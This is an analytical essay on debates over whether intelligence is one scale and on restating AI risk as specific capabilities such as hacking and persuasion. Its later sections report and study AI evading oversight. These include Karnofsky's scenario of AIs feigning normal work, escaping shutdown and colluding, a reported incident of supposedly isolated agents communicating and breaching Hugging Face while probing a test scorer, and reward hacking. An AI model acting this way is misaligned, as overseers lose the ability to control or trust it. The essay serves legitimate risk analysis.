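Kelly, Chollet and LeCun directed much of their criticism at the idea of a single scale of intelligence, and defenders of the risk argument answered in three ways. Some kept the scale and gave machines enormous scores on it. Some used it as an illustration and warned readers not to take it literally. Others dropped it and described what a system could do. Hassabis did this when he cited the Boeing 747 in reply to LeCun, and Yudkowsky did it when he told Chollet's readers to call the gap between people and chimpanzees whatever they liked. The best-known examples don't establish how common each answer is, and one writer may give more than one.

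### An IQ of 12,952

Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, an essay on his blog Wait But Why, kept the single scale of intelligence. He imagined a computer that takes decades to reach a four-year-old's understanding of the world. Within an hour of that, it produces a theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, and ninety minutes later it is "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". He added that smart means an IQ of 130 and stupid means 85, but "we don't have a word for an IQ of 12,952". *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, a post on kottke.org, reproduces the passage.

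An IQ of 12,952 is inconsistent with being 170,000 times as intelligent as the average person. If IQ were an amount of intelligence, 12,952 would be only about 130 times the average of 100, and 170,000 times the average would be 17 million. As a real IQ score, 12,952 would be as meaningless as 10,000.

Bostrom used the example of a machine with an IQ of 6,455 to show how little we would learn from such a number. Chollet's complaint about talk of an IQ of 10,000 and Kelly's comparison with loudness fit Urban's essay much better than they fit Bostrom's passage.

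However, people worried about AI recommended Urban's essay to newcomers, so critics of the single scale are not attacking a straw man. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, called it "a perfect primer for the layperson" on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, included Urban in an audio series of its core readings. Knowledge at Wharton counts Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the fans of Urban's blog.

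Even without the numbers, Urban's story includes the claim that a machine with a small child's grasp of the world could unify physics within an hour. The IQ score is no reason to believe this. Kelly's point about experiments also applies, since physicists may need data that no accelerator has yet produced to test such a theory.

In June 2024, Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, told shareholders that AI 10,000 times smarter than people would arrive within ten years. He was promoting the technology, so he hardly counts as a defender of the risk argument, but his claim has the same fault as Urban's, because a multiple needs a unit and intelligence has none. Amodei's description of millions of AI copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, is easier to examine because speed and numbers do have units.

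### A scale with a warning

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander loosely adapted Bostrom's book in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). To explain how fast machines might overtake people, he invented an extended IQ scale, and he warned in capital letters that IQ does not work this way and that the scale is only an example. Rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, a "village idiot" 60, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. If computers gain two points a year, they need 50 years to go from the average person to Einstein, which gives people plenty of time to prepare.

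Alexander then argues that this spacing is probably wrong. Evolution took about 50 million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, but only about five million from chimpanzees to humans. The difference between an average person and Einstein is just random variation. He therefore proposes a second scale, with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. Computers still gain two points a year, but on this scale they get from the average person to Einstein in one year.

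The computers are the same in both forecasts. Alexander was right that the slow forecast depended on an arbitrary spacing, but his second spacing is arbitrary too. It gives 30 points to the first 50 million years of evolution and 38 to the next five million, which cover the step from chimpanzee to human. If points were proportional to years of evolution, that step would be worth only three.

| Spacing of the scale | Chimpanzee to average person | Average person to Einstein |
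|---|---|---|
| Alexander's first scale | 35 years | 50 years |
| Alexander's second scale | 19 years | 1 year |
| In proportion to years of evolution | 1.5 years | No time at all |

How long evolution took to make a change is evidence of how hard that change was for natural selection, but engineers may find different things hard. Computers beat people at arithmetic decades before they could reliably recognise a cat, although many animals can recognise a cat and very few can do any arithmetic.

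Alexander's evidence from the board game Go is better, because it records what programs could do. In 1997, the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. He writes that as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Like the chess evidence, this covers only one narrow skill, but it shows that a machine can improve from the level of a good professional to that of a champion in months.

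Alexander uses the invented IQ again later in the FAQ, without repeating the warning. He asks what would happen if someone moved a human-level program to a computer 200 times as powerful. He thinks a jump in IQ from 100 to 20,000 might be a stretch, but wonders about 200 or 300. He then gives a version that doesn't use IQ, in which the program has exactly the same thoughts 200 times faster. At that speed, a scientist who made a breakthrough every five years would make one about every nine days.

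Alexander's reliance on a single scale weakens his argument most when he discusses persuasion. He says that persuading people is a different kind of skill from proving theorems, and Kelly would agree. But he then suggests that a mind as far beyond us as we are beyond lions might match or exceed the most charming sociopaths. He is using the machine's overall level to make a particular skill plausible. A warning about IQ doesn't justify that step, which needs evidence that, in machines, skill in other areas brings skill at persuasion.

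### Felten and Russell on Kelly

In the reply to Kelly that Princeton CITP published in 2017, the computer scientist Ed Felten left open whether intelligence has one dimension or many, and argued that "smarter" would still have a meaning if it had many. His example was the centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw and hit, among other things. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at each of these, and is therefore a better centre fielder than he is. Felten added that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true, since a machine "only needs to outperform us".

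One reader replied that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but may not understand those of intelligence as well. This is a serious problem for measuring intelligence itself. It matters less to Felten's argument, because we can compare a machine with people at the jobs people do without knowing how either mind works.

Felten answered Kelly's list and refuted the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. But he gave little evidence against Kelly's stronger claim, that no single machine will do everything better than we do. Felten expected machines to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, and thought humans and machines might each be better at some things for quite a while. During that time, the world would look much as Kelly predicted.

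The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the book, he agrees that intelligence has many sides and calls it "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine. He says that a machine could surpass us in every relevant dimension, but that his case doesn't need this. He points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees. That would be "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because we let them. Alexander's *Book Review* (2020) on Slate Star Codex quotes this passage from the book.

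The chimpanzee memory example is weaker than it looks. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa found that a young chimpanzee was better than university students at recalling where digits had flashed on a screen. In later experiments, people could match him with practice. Russell could have used Kelly's own example of the squirrel instead, since squirrels remember thousands of hiding places and people still decide what happens to their forests.

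Russell's reply is stronger than Felten's because it doesn't require a machine to be better than humans at everything. One species can control another while being worse at some things. But Russell doesn't explain in his reply to Kelly which abilities give control. Humans owe much of their power over chimpanzees to language, tools and large groups, so a machine would need some equivalent advantage over us. Bostrom lists six such advantages, which he calls superpowers.

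Russell also lists arguments that he says "hardly merit refutation". One is that no physical quantity can be infinite, so worries about superintelligence are overblown. This is close to Kelly's fourth heresy, although Russell doesn't attribute it to him. Kelly had gone further and asked whether humans might already be at the maximum. Russell's only answer in the article is to ask what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

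Kelly attacked the line in Bostrom's chart but did not discuss the superpowers Bostrom describes in the same book, which do not depend on the line.

### Pinker and the fast Einstein

The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a different objection in a 2022 essay on language models such as GPT-3. Aaronson (2022) published the essay with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, shortly before he began a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety.

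Pinker called the concept of general intelligence in machines meaningless. He thought most descriptions of it were either circular, because they say "smarter" without defining it, or mystical, because they describe a power to solve any problem. He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. In his example, a basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid if the team is trying to lose, and a strategy that is smart under professional rules can be stupid under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future would bring "just better and better gadgets".

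His definition resembles Legg and Hutter's, but they combine an agent's results across environments, while he treats each pairing of goal and environment as a separate intelligence. The basketball example doesn't justify this. Andrew Gauthier, one of Aaronson's readers, pointed out that the same player can come up with strategies under either set of rules. The ability to find strategies serves many goals, even if a particular strategy suits only one.

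Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever outlined an ideal model of general intelligence. Another reader answered with AIXI, which is such a model, although no computer can run it.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. Instead, he gave the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson added fast versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and Pinker himself, and imagined thousands of copies working together. He thought these machines would soon become the main intellectual force on Earth. He argued that if anything could plainly count as a superintelligence, the remaining question was whether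 engineers could build it.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted much of quantum physics, and he thought only a world government could save humanity, which Pinker considered neither prescient nor practicable. A machine that thought like Einstein, but much faster, would reach such opinions in seconds. This is a good objection to treating genius as one quantity that improves everything, but it doesn't show that the machine would be harmless or unimpressive, since it would still discover relativity within days.

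Pinker's argument about speed is more serious. He argued that searching a thousand times faster helps very little, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a thousandfold speed-up lets a blind search cover theories only about ten bits longer. Aaronson answered that Pinker had changed the example. The machine in the original example simulates Einstein, so it has his talent for avoiding most bad theories as well as the extra speed.

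Aaronson's answer deals with blind search, but discoveries could also get harder for a brilliant scientist. Suppose a scientist's first discovery takes one year of thinking and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. In a 40-year career, the scientist makes five discoveries. A copy running a thousand times faster does 40,000 years of thinking in the same period but makes only 15 discoveries. If every discovery took one year of thinking, the copy would make 40,000 and the original 40.

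Nobody knows how much more a scientist would achieve by thinking faster. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who commented on the exchange, imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected atomic theory and relativity, and expected thousands of mediocre papers but no great breakthroughs. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 in a day, but doubted that anyone could be confident about how much more would follow. Aaronson allowed that Einstein might not have had much more to say even with a thousand years, but called this a "radical, non-obvious position".

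Pinker's strongest point was that science also depends on particle accelerators, laboratories and clinical trials, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by the same amount. Aaronson had already accepted that his sped-up Einstein would have to wait a long time, by its own clock, for people to run experiments. The point limits what such machines could achieve, but it does not show that the idea of them is incoherent. The wait would also depend on the problem. Mateus Araújo, another reader, argued that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, so a machine could have found it 43 years before Einstein did. That may be too generous, since it is easier to see which facts mattered once the answer is known.

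Aaronson's best reply came in the comments, where he accepted, for the sake of argument, Pinker's view of AIs as gadgets. He supposed that every AI has a narrow goal, such as proving a particular theorem or making a successful romantic comedy, but that for any such goal an AI can outperform the best people in the world. Humans would then have no intellectual work that a machine couldn't do better. This argument doesn't depend on a general mind or a scale of intelligence, so Pinker's claim that there are many kinds of intelligence doesn't count against it.

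Pinker was mostly criticising retellings of the original arguments. In the exchange he quoted none of the standard definitions of superintelligence, and neither Good nor Bostrom defined it as the power to solve any problem. But his charge of vagueness was fair in Aaronson's case, because Aaronson had said he couldn't define superintelligence.

### Whether human g extends to machines

The writer Sarah Constantin then made a more careful case for keeping a scale. Pinker defends g as a summary of differences between people, so she asked why it shouldn't still make sense well beyond the highest level seen in people, even if not at infinity. Aaronson relayed her question to Pinker and published his answer in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* in July 2022.

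Pinker compared g to an overall rating for cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but this doesn't explain how engines work or how to build a "supervehicle". He added that if superintelligence meant sky-high scores on IQ tests, computers had reached it by the 1970s. A few lines of code could repeat strings of digits far better than any person, and old programs could beat people at vocabulary tests, but none of this helped cure cancer. Pinker was right here, since the correlations behind g were measured in people.

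Pinker was less convincing when he compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can imagine flight, X-ray vision and great strength in one body, he wrote, but no single physiology produces them all. Aaronson replied that Pinker had shifted from saying that superintelligence made no sense to saying that nobody could build it. A perpetual motion machine makes sense as an idea but breaks the laws of physics, whereas Aaronson knew of no law that a superintelligence would break. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why one device should play music, do calculations and send messages to friends. The computer does all three because each is a way of processing information. Evidence is needed to show whether mental abilities have as much in common, and the analogy doesn't provide it.

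In the same reply, Aaronson came close to treating intelligence as a scale again. He explained superintelligence by describing a mind that would be to von Neumann, in understanding and insight, what von Neumann was to an average person. Unlike his earlier examples of faster thought and better performance at particular tasks, this comparison assumes that the two gaps can be compared in size.

Pinker also asked why anyone would want to duplicate a whole human when it is hard enough to build a tool that does one thing well, such as driving. In June he had written that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. Its successors now do both and also write software. Companies had a reason to build broad systems even if they didn't want to duplicate a human, because one model can serve many kinds of customer.

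### Strong people and smart machines

A year later, Alexander answered the charge that the idea of an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a single real essence. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he argued that "intelligence" is an ordinary concept, shorthand for abilities that tend to go together.

Alexander compares intelligence to physical strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and nearly every other test. We can say this without assuming that strength has an essence. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, since each might win some of the tests. Similarly, Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but it may be impossible to say whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

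This is a good answer to the charge, and it includes a concession to Kelly, who is right that some minds cannot be ranked against each other. Alexander supports the concept of intelligence with a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. He compares this with a correlation of 0.76 between the strength of a person's two hands. But he says that "strength" would be a worthless concept if its parts were uncorrelated, so his defence of "intelligence" holds for machines only if their abilities are correlated too.

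He thinks they do, and proposes a general rule that people, animals and artefacts that are better at SAT mathematics are also better at the verbal part. His evidence is thin. Cows and fish can't take either part, and GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at almost everything, partly because it came four years later. A pocket calculator is a counterexample. The factor studies of AI models support his claim better, although those correlations may come from the models' size and how developers train them.

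The "bitter lesson" in Alexander's title comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that researchers who program their own understanding into an AI tend to lose to those who just add computing power and data. Alexander infers that a bigger, better-arranged network with more data will probably do better at a very wide range of tasks. He does not claim it would surpass people at all of these tasks, and notes that humans don't surpass chimpanzees at everything.

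To show that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Someone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger. But they gain strength only once and need a second box to gain more, just as Chiang's compiler improves itself once and stops. Alexander also counts the invention of writing and the addition of iodine to people's diets as past intelligence explosions. Both made people smarter in a practical sense, but neither set off the rapid, repeated improvement that Good described.

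Alexander says he has shown only that an intelligence explosion is coherent, not that it will happen. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten made the same distinction. One who had worked in drug development recalled that discoveries came easily when the field was new and then slowed almost to nothing, even as techniques improved, and expected AI to follow the same course. Alexander did not need to answer this objection, because he was replying to an accusation he saw on Twitter about the word "intelligence". But it is the stronger objection to Good's argument, and it would still apply if everyone agreed on what the word means.

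### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, explain their use of "intelligence" in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an answer on the book's website. They compare the word to "engine". A rocket motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn some other kind of energy into motion. Similarly, they count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, and they divide that work into predicting what will happen and steering events towards an outcome.

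Defenders argue that there is almost only one fair way to score predictions. Suppose a forecaster believes the sky has an 80 per cent chance of being blue. If the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, reporting 80 per cent scores 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while claiming certainty scores 0.8, so this rule rewards exaggeration. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, reporting 80 per cent averages about −0.50 and claiming 90 per cent averages about −0.54. Claiming certainty averages minus infinity, because the forecaster will sometimes be wrong. The honest report therefore scores best. Other rules also reward honesty, but the logarithm also gives the same total whether the forecaster answers one combined question about the sky's colour and the ground's wetness or two separate ones.

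An objective rule for scoring predictions still doesn't put all minds on one scale, because someone has to choose the questions, just as someone had to choose the weights for Legg and Hutter's environments. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a neutral choice, however, because they compare minds task by task. Their book describes a superintelligence as much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem where people leave substantial room for improvement.

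Two excellent forecasters with the same information will give similar forecasts, but skill at steering towards an outcome doesn't determine which outcome to pursue, so two excellent generals may fight on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training can make an AI's predictions more accurate without making its aims any closer to ours. A system that steers well towards any outcome people don't want could harm them, even without the "alpha-male lust for domination" that Pinker says people wrongly imagine in an intelligent tool.

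Reason's critical review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that markets also predict and steer, and so meet this definition. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, and use the stock market as an example of a narrow predictor and the chess program Stockfish as one of a narrow steerer. Neither is dangerous in the way they fear, so a system can be intelligent in their sense, and superhuman in its own field, without threatening anyone. To show that AI is dangerous, they must also show that developers will build one system that predicts and steers well across most of the work that gives people control, and that it will steer towards something people don't want.

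## The risk argument stated in terms of particular capabilities

Yudkowsky and Soares need a claim about the work that gives people control. The whole risk argument can start from that work, without assigning any mind an overall level of intelligence:

1. Certain abilities, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and scientific research, are together enough to gain power over people and keep it.
2. AI systems could become better at these things than human organisations are.
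3. Some of those systems might use their abilities against human interests.
4. People could therefore lose control of their future, perhaps for good.

The comparison is with organisations because a machine would have to overcome them. A program that hacks better than any individual might still lose to a security agency with thousands of staff and its own AI systems.

Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions does not affect this argument, since each premise concerns particular tasks. His denial that minds can be general matters more, because the second premise would be false if no machine, or group of machines, could do more than one or two of the tasks. It would also be false if people could already do most of them nearly as well as possible. His point about slow experiments counts against the first premise, because even a brilliant strategist may achieve little without factories.

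None of these criticisms applies to the third premise, which is about what systems would do with their abilities. That premise needs its own evidence, because a system could have a dangerous ability and not use it to do harm, just as a skilled safe-cracker may spend a career opening safes for people who have lost the key.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out a longer version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns systems with three properties:

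- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to show, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

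By this definition, AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it chooses its words to reach some objective.

Carlsmith says his argument depends very little on the word "intelligence". He calls intelligence "highly multi-dimensional" but, like Felten, thinks comparisons are still possible. He invites anyone who dislikes the word to substitute a list of abilities, such as planning, learning and remembering. His argument also doesn't require human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. It does require a way to compare machines with people at each task, which is easier for hacking than for political strategy.

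His argument has six premises. In 2021 he gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
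| Some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The top row is most directly about what machines can do. If Carlsmith had been certain of it, his total would have risen only to about 8 per cent, and a critic who persuaded him to halve its probability would have lowered the total to about 2.6 per cent. Capability also matters in the row about permanent loss, which requires that people be unable to stop the systems. Still, much of his doubt is about whether the systems would seek power at all, and knowing whether intelligence is a single scale wouldn't resolve that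 doubt.

The numbers are his own judgements, which he calls highly unstable. He also admits that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise. Some systems that meet it would be too weak to threaten anyone, let alone disempower humanity, and he has not heard of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

Carlsmith's argument requires machines that outperform the best humans on at least one task. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, dropped that requirement in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagined an AI system that can do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer, and asked how many copies its owner could run.

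Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the system could afterwards run many copies of it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. That much computing would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky also estimates several hundred million copies, which he puts at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies with the same hardware.

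Karnofsky argues that switching off the computers might not stop the AIs, because they could make it look as though they were still doing their jobs, or recruit people to rent servers for them. Once they had somewhere safe from shutdown, they could build up money, allies and weapons. He thinks that having many companies with their own AIs would offer little protection, because he assumes that the AIs would coordinate with one another against people.

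Karnofsky's argument doesn't require infinite intelligence, or even intelligence above the best human's. Even if Chollet is right that people learn almost as efficiently as anything can, 317 million tireless workers would still be formidable. Bostrom would call such a population a collective superintelligence if it performed well enough, even if no member were superhuman.

The argument does depend on the system being general, in the sense of covering the range of human abilities, and on copies taking little computing to run. If each copy took a hundred times as much computing, there would be about three million of them, which is a large workforce but only the population of a small country. Copies also share the original's weaknesses. If the original can't learn from experience, neither can the copies, and adding more won't help. People in a human population of the same size have different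 strengths and can correct one another.

### How much generality comes back

Carlsmith's version still requires some generality because it includes strategic awareness. A system has to know something about computers, its owners and the law to work out what would happen if people tried to switch it off. Carlsmith's standard is that the system can answer such questions about as well as humans can, and he says that this awareness comes in degrees. So the argument depends on a broad understanding of the human world, but not on universal intelligence or a ranking of all minds.

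Language models begin with much of this breadth, because they learn from what people have written about nearly everything. Carlsmith adds that a system must use its knowledge when it makes plans, so a good answer to a question about shutdown doesn't prove strategic awareness. But a system might need less breadth than his definition suggests. One that understood only computer networks and the habits of a few engineers might be able to copy itself to another server, though it wouldn't know how to run a country.

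The abilities don't all have to be in one program. Carlsmith allows an advanced system to consist of many smaller ones, provided that together they can do the tasks. The danger then depends on whether the smaller systems cooperate, which should be easiest for copies of one model.

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about copies. During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The incident shows that agents may still communicate when they are meant to be isolated, but these agents all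 had similar tasks, so it doesn't show that AIs working for rival companies would join forces.

### Whether capable systems would turn against people

Carlsmith supports the third premise by arguing that power helps with almost any objective. A system with a long project to finish will usually do better if it stays switched on and has more money and computers. It can therefore have a reason to resist people without disliking them or wanting to dominate. This answers part of LeCun's objection, but it shows only that a system may have an incentive to resist. A system whose objective ends within days has little use for world domination, and developers may be able to train systems to accept correction.

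Karnofsky leaves the question for later essays. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that try to overthrow humanity, and argues only that the attempt could succeed.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found the evidence on power-seeking concerning but inconclusive. In many cases, systems had exploited flaws in their instructions, for example by scoring points without doing the task, but there was no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes.

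BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that by late 2026, AI agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, and had sometimes succeeded. These incidents directly support a weak form of the third premise, in which AI systems use a dangerous ability against people who never agreed to it. They are much weaker evidence of a drive to gain lasting power. For example, METR judged that the Hugging Face attack, though it breached security, was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked.

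### Separate thresholds in company rules

AI companies already use capability-based claims in their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. The version published in April 2025 has two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job itself |
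| Cyber | Removes obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

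In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber. That designation alone doesn't show how good Astra is at biology or AI research, because a model can be at a different level in each area.

Anthropic also separates these abilities. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It judged that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Karnofsky now works at Anthropic on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains such thresholds.

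The lists cover only part of what Carlsmith worries about. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in the April 2025 version, and none of the three areas covers political or military strategy. Testing abilities one at a time could also miss a dangerous combination. A model slightly below the Critical level at hacking might do more harm than one above it, if it were also excellent at planning and at deceiving its supervisors. Some thresholds also describe help for human criminals, which is a different danger from a system acting on its own.

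### What "superintelligence" means in politics

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute later counted 71,390 signatures. The full statement, given in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is a single sentence that doesn't define superintelligence. Its introduction, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks".

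This definition is close to Bostrom's, which also compares machines with people task by task. But it sets the standard so high that the ban might not cover Karnofsky's scenario. A company could run 317 million copies of a system that is only as good as a human remote worker, without building anything that outperforms all humans. The ban would apply only if somebody counted all the copies as one system.

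A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar has a lower standard (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, September 2026). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if it can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if people could easily modify it to do so. That would include Karnofsky's remote worker. It might also include systems already in use, since the summary doesn't specify how broad the range has to be.

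Sanders and Casar add a second definition based on a particular capability. A system qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition describes the danger directly, but nobody can safely test for it. A regulator would have to infer the capability from narrower tests of hacking, planning and evading shutdown, and so would again need separate thresholds.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its commitments at length, and none of them defines the term. The signatories promise to monitor what "frontier models" can do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. These promises don't depend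 on what "super intelligence" means.

An executive order that Trump signed the same day does define "Super Intelligence", but gives it the same definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That would include a program that recommends films. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, though only Congress can change the statutory one, as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains.

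In November 2026, Canada, France, four other countries and ten AI companies backed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) refers to "frontier models". BetaKit reports that the signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of such models, which they can do without agreeing on what superintelligence is.

### Power instead of intelligence

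The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor also want to avoid the word, but they reject the conclusion that people are likely to lose control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They argue that people should focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Vinding, they attribute most of humanity's power to its tools and knowledge.

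Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems may keep becoming more capable. In their view, people would lose control only if greater capability gave the systems more power and that power escaped human control. Many people who fear superintelligence concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent systems from gaining so much power. Companies can limit a system's access to what its job requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hand over important decisions over decades, after systems have proved reliable at less important ones. More and more human work would then consist of supervising AI.

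This is a serious objection to the first premise, that certain abilities are enough to gain power. A superb military planner with no army, money or internet connection could not gain power through planning ability alone. But hacking and persuasion are ways to get access to such resources. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how well ordinary security holds against a system good at both. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

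Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They disputed that adoption would be slow, pointing out that people in cautious professions were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. They also denied that AI progress has strict speed limits. They argued that control would not be enough without alignment, which means giving a system goals that match what people want, because people can't rely on restraints to contain a system much more capable than they are.

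Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, questions whether gradual effects would make AI a normal technology. A change can come slowly and still be hard to control. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* observes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. If so, supervisors may have to approve decisions they no longer understand well enough to question.

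The Hugging Face attack tested ordinary controls on a small scale. It took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Isolation failed, but investigators found the cause and OpenAI moved to contain the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the recovery, though Alexander can reply that it took a week. The damage was limited in this case, but a week would be a long time if the agents were using it to secure servers of their own.

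The two camps narrowed their disagreement in a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger general systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, and that people should not yet let AI make important decisions or run critical systems.
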